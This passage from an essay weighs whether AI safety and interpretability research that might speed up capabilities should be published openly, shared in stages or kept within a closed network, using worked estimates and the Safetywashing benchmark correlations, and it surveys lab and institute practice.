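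A long enough record can narrow that range, but 50 harmless papers are too few. Suppose researchers have published 1,000 comparable theory papers and none led to a breakthrough. The chance of seeing no breakthroughs is 0.7% at a rate of one in 200, 61% at one in 2,000, and 95% at one in 20,000. The record therefore nearly rules out the most worried colleague's estimate of one in 200, and the expected effect falls from 11 hours to 1.6.

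This discount applies only if the new paper resembles the old ones. If earlier theories were harmless only because they explained so little, their record is poor evidence about the first theory that works. Recent papers also shouldn't count fully as harmless, since an idea can take years to reach a leading model.

The estimate of the ordinary effect may also be too low. The post *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares about 300,000 AI workers with about 300 people working on alignment, but argues that safety research isn't negligible by comparison. In 2022, the machine-learning conference ICML had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, and few of them concerned the kind that matters for very powerful AI, which safety researchers choose to study. The post's guess is that a safety researcher in such a niche effectively has about ten competitors.

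If that kind of robustness accounts for 1% of a year's progress towards powerful AI, a tenth of it is nearly nine hours of progress. Dividing the year's progress equally among 300,000 workers gives each of them under two minutes. But no data support the figure of ten competitors, and a niche may be small because it contributes little, in which case 1% is too high.

### What a benchmark can detect

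Once a method is finished, researchers can measure part of the ordinary effect by scoring safety and general capability separately, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside propose the same test. They add that the trend across existing image models predicts an anomaly-detection score of only about 88% even with perfect ImageNet accuracy, so a higher score requires methods that beat the trend.

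Hendrycks later helped apply the idea to safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the direction along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. Then they measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

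MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 0.62. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. These two tests, which researchers often use to measure alignment with human preferences, therefore measure general ability about as well as tests designed for it. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would have a low correlation, so they recommend measuring the correlation.

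A high correlation between a safety score and general capabilities suggests that people could raise the score simply by building stronger models. But a low correlation doesn't show that research on the problem is harmless, because it only compares existing models and doesn't measure what other people later do with a paper.

A benchmark run at publication can therefore detect a breakthrough only if the paper contains a working method that already shows an advantage at the size and on the abilities tested. Translation benchmarks would have identified the transformer as a breakthrough, but academic tests would have missed InstructGPT, despite its commercial value. The induction-heads paper introduced no improved model, so there was nothing to test, and the same would be true of the general theory. Evaluators can measure o for many projects, but p, s and t remain a matter of judgement.

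Researchers could repeat the check two years later on the designs that cite a paper. By then it would be too late to withhold the paper, but the results would help them estimate p for the next one.

### When the safety benefit has a heavy tail too

Hendrycks and Woodside think researchers should aim for the rare projects with very large safety benefits. They argue that such projects exist because research success depends on factors that multiply, such as time, judgement, collaborators and computing power. A person who is twice as strong as a colleague on each of five factors would have twice the impact if the factors added up, but 32 times if they multiplied.

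They also want researchers to avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect, and think this is easy in more than a dozen areas. For example, almost no paper on adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberately misleading inputs) has improved accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Bushnaq doubts that the two aims are compatible. He compares the science of neural networks to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. He thinks reliable alignment may require understanding neural networks well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it, and that anyone who understood that much could probably also build much stronger models.

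Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use its understanding of networks to guide what they learn during training. It presents this as a way to give models human values, but a developer who can choose what a model learns can also choose its skills. Bushnaq has not concluded that all such work should stay private, and Goodfire published his *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026.

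Research can greatly benefit safety without advancing capabilities much when the benefit comes from wide adoption instead of deep insight. Hendrycks and Woodside give the design of metrics as an example of work that can redirect a whole field, and a good measure of deception could do that without revealing how to build a stronger model. Bushnaq's objection is much stronger for a theory of learning, and the decision to publish one depends on whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

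*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* proposes judging research by how much it helps safety relative to how much it advances capabilities, instead of sorting it into one or the other. On this view, RLHF does both, and the problem with it is that it mostly helps with the kind of alignment companies need to sell products. The post also warns that people who join AI companies to work on safety tend to settle for projects whose ratio is just good enough to defend to their friends.

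Heavy tails don't necessarily change the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. Suppose 999 safety papers in 1,000 each advance safety by ten minutes and capabilities by one, and the remaining paper does a thousand times as much of both. That paper roughly doubles both totals, and the ratio stays at ten to one. Someone who has seen only ordinary papers will underestimate the benefit and the harm by the same factor, and will still make the right decision.

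The ratio does change if capabilities researchers ignore ordinary safety papers but rush to use an exceptional one. Capabilities researchers far outnumber safety researchers, and their employers can test an idea at scale within weeks. If this makes the exceptional paper's effect on capabilities 20 times larger, the paper advances capabilities by 14 days and safety by 7. The ratio over all 1,000 papers then falls from 10 to slightly below 1. Averaging each paper's own ratio would hide this change, because that average is still 9.99.

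Speed can matter even if companies and safety researchers would eventually benefit equally from an insight. If companies can exploit it in three months, safety researchers need two years to build a safeguard from it, and powerful AI arrives in 18 months, the insight will have advanced capabilities before the safeguard is ready. The cap on counterfactual impact can also favor publishing, because when companies were about to find an improvement anyway, publishing it does little extra harm and may bring its safety use forward by years.

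How much safety benefit we lose by withholding a dangerous paper also depends on whether the large benefits and the large harms come from the same papers. If they don't, we lose only what an ordinary paper would contribute. Bushnaq expects that they do, in which case holding back the dangerous papers also holds back the most useful ones, and the remaining way to improve the ratio of benefit to harm is to control who reads them.

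### Publishing openly by default

In the 2023 debate about interpretability, several researchers wanted to publish nearly everything. A contributor who signed only as Richard thought many other things were more worrying than the harm from publishing. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, argued that the field is crucial but still not very good at its task, so it needs many more people, including academics who are excited about capabilities. He thinks "do no harm" is an unrealistic standard and that trying to trace indirect effects leads to paralysis. He especially wants newcomers to worry less, because a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

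One commenter argued that openness also favors interpretability over capabilities research, because interpretability has far fewer researchers and a useful result speeds it up proportionally more. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, added that most methods for making models easier to interpret also make them worse at their tasks, so those methods are safer to publish.

Nobody can take back a result once it is published, even if publishing it was a mistake. Nanda makes an exception to openness for results that would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He also thinks the choice of project matters more than the choice to publish, since research that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing. But this moves the judgement to the start of a project, when researchers know least about what they will find. That is fine for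 the narrow evaluation, because five minutes of acceleration is too little to justify a meeting. With the general theory, researchers who follow this rule must either abandon potentially valuable work or accept the full risk.

### Circulating papers in stages

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed that researchers publish low-risk work widely, but first show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations. Researchers have many options between a private document and a conference paper, though it is hard to control who reads the work. A post on a specialist forum usually reaches few people outside the safety community, but Nanda's study of how small networks suddenly learn arithmetic spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

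The best argument for publishing in stages is that researchers can still decide whether to publish widely while they wait, and colleagues may notice a use they missed. The benefit depends on how often colleagues do. If they catch one breakthrough in five, about the same share as the weak screen in the earlier example, the theory project's expected effect falls from 11 hours to about nine. The drawback is that every theory paper reaches most of its readers late.

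*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a formal version with four levels of disclosure. Researchers can release everything, release it with sensitive details removed, share those details only with vetted outsiders, or announce that a result exists and release it later. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert must record its reasons and a date for reconsidering. Its members sign a public log, and anyone who objects can ask for a new committee.

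The date and the log reduce the danger that a temporary restriction becomes permanent. But Navaie designed the procedure for misuse and trade secrets, so the committee has to state who could misuse the result, how, and on what scale. It can do that for a method of breaking a model's safeguards, but not for a theory that might inspire a better network in five years. The committee would probably have to release the theory under these rules, unless the form also required it to estimate the chance of a breakthrough and how soon others would find it.

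### Sharing only within a committed community

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that interpretability researchers should stop publishing openly once their insights could significantly advance capabilities. He would like a network across organisations whose members share insights freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. In 2023, he thought the field was still far from such insights and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before they understood enough to make AI safe.

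Sharing research through a network is the only one of the three policies that still works when the same papers produce both the benefit and the harm. It can in principle limit an insight to people who will use it only for safety, whereas screening papers can't separate the insight's two uses.

Soares acknowledges that sharing less widely slows research down. The commenter 1a3orn thought that people underestimate this slowdown because they picture interpretability as a theory that one great insight will complete. Interpretability also produces tools, and tools improve through thousands of small changes as people use them, as cars, guns and the programming library PyTorch did. If 50 user suggestions each improve a tool by 10%, and the gains multiply, the tool becomes 117 times better. A closed community that finds only five of those improvements makes it 1.6 times better. 1a3orn would accept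 AI arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none whose central claim had been independently verified. The sample is small and only one person assessed it, but a closed network would leave even fewer people able to check a result.

Restricting publication can improve the ratio of safety progress to capabilities acceleration but reduce the net benefit. Suppose the theory project would advance safety by 20 hours if published openly, alongside its 11 hours of acceleration, and that sharing it only within a closed network would preserve 30% of the benefit and 10% of the harm. The network improves the ratio from 1.8 to 5.5. But if an hour of acceleration is as bad as an hour of safety progress is good, open publication has a net benefit of 9 hours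 and the network 4.9. If acceleration is twice as bad, open publication does net harm of 2 hours, while the network still has a net benefit of 3.8. The network becomes the better choice once acceleration is about 1.4 times as bad.

Promises within a network don't bind anyone outside it, and Soares thinks it is much more important for openly published capabilities research to become private. His institute, MIRI, has since proposed legal limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), its draft treaty between the United States and China, would restrict large training runs and research in certain sensitive areas. If the treaty worked, safety researchers could publish more freely, because fewer people would be allowed to use their insights to build stronger models.

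### What companies and institutes do

AI companies already keep some safety research to themselves, though concern about accelerating capabilities is only one possible reason. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, while Steven Adler, another former employee, remembered resistance to publishing such work. These accounts may concern different research, since French-Owen was writing mainly about practical problems such as hate speech and prompt injection.

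Two Anthropic researchers described a more open practice, in which teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it up. One of them said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when that hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. These are personal accounts, not written rules. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo is more definite, but it covers papers of strategic value to the company.

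A company has commercial reasons to withhold safety research. Customers may prefer the only model with a certain safeguard, and a technique that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. A company that withholds such a result can still use it, so the leading developer gets the capability gain while researchers elsewhere lose the safety benefit, which is close to the reverse of what Soares wants. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar motive, reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what independent evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

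In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to privately share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. This is structured like a closed network, but its members are developing the most capable models.

Research institutes have been more explicit about the risk of accelerating capabilities. Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how networks learn, is the nearest real equivalent of the general theory project. *Announcing Timaeus*, from 2023, warned that fundamental progress might speed up capabilities. When someone asked whether the group would consider not publishing by default, it replied that this was already its policy and that it decided project by project. It judged that its current projects posed no significant risk.

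In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute launched a larger nonprofit, Sequent, which has since become Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language models, leads it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that its founders think alignment research is not on track. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a review for harmful uses. Timaeus and Resolution both examine individual projects, and the main difference is that somebody at Resolution has to make the case against publishing a paper, rather than for it as at Timaeus.
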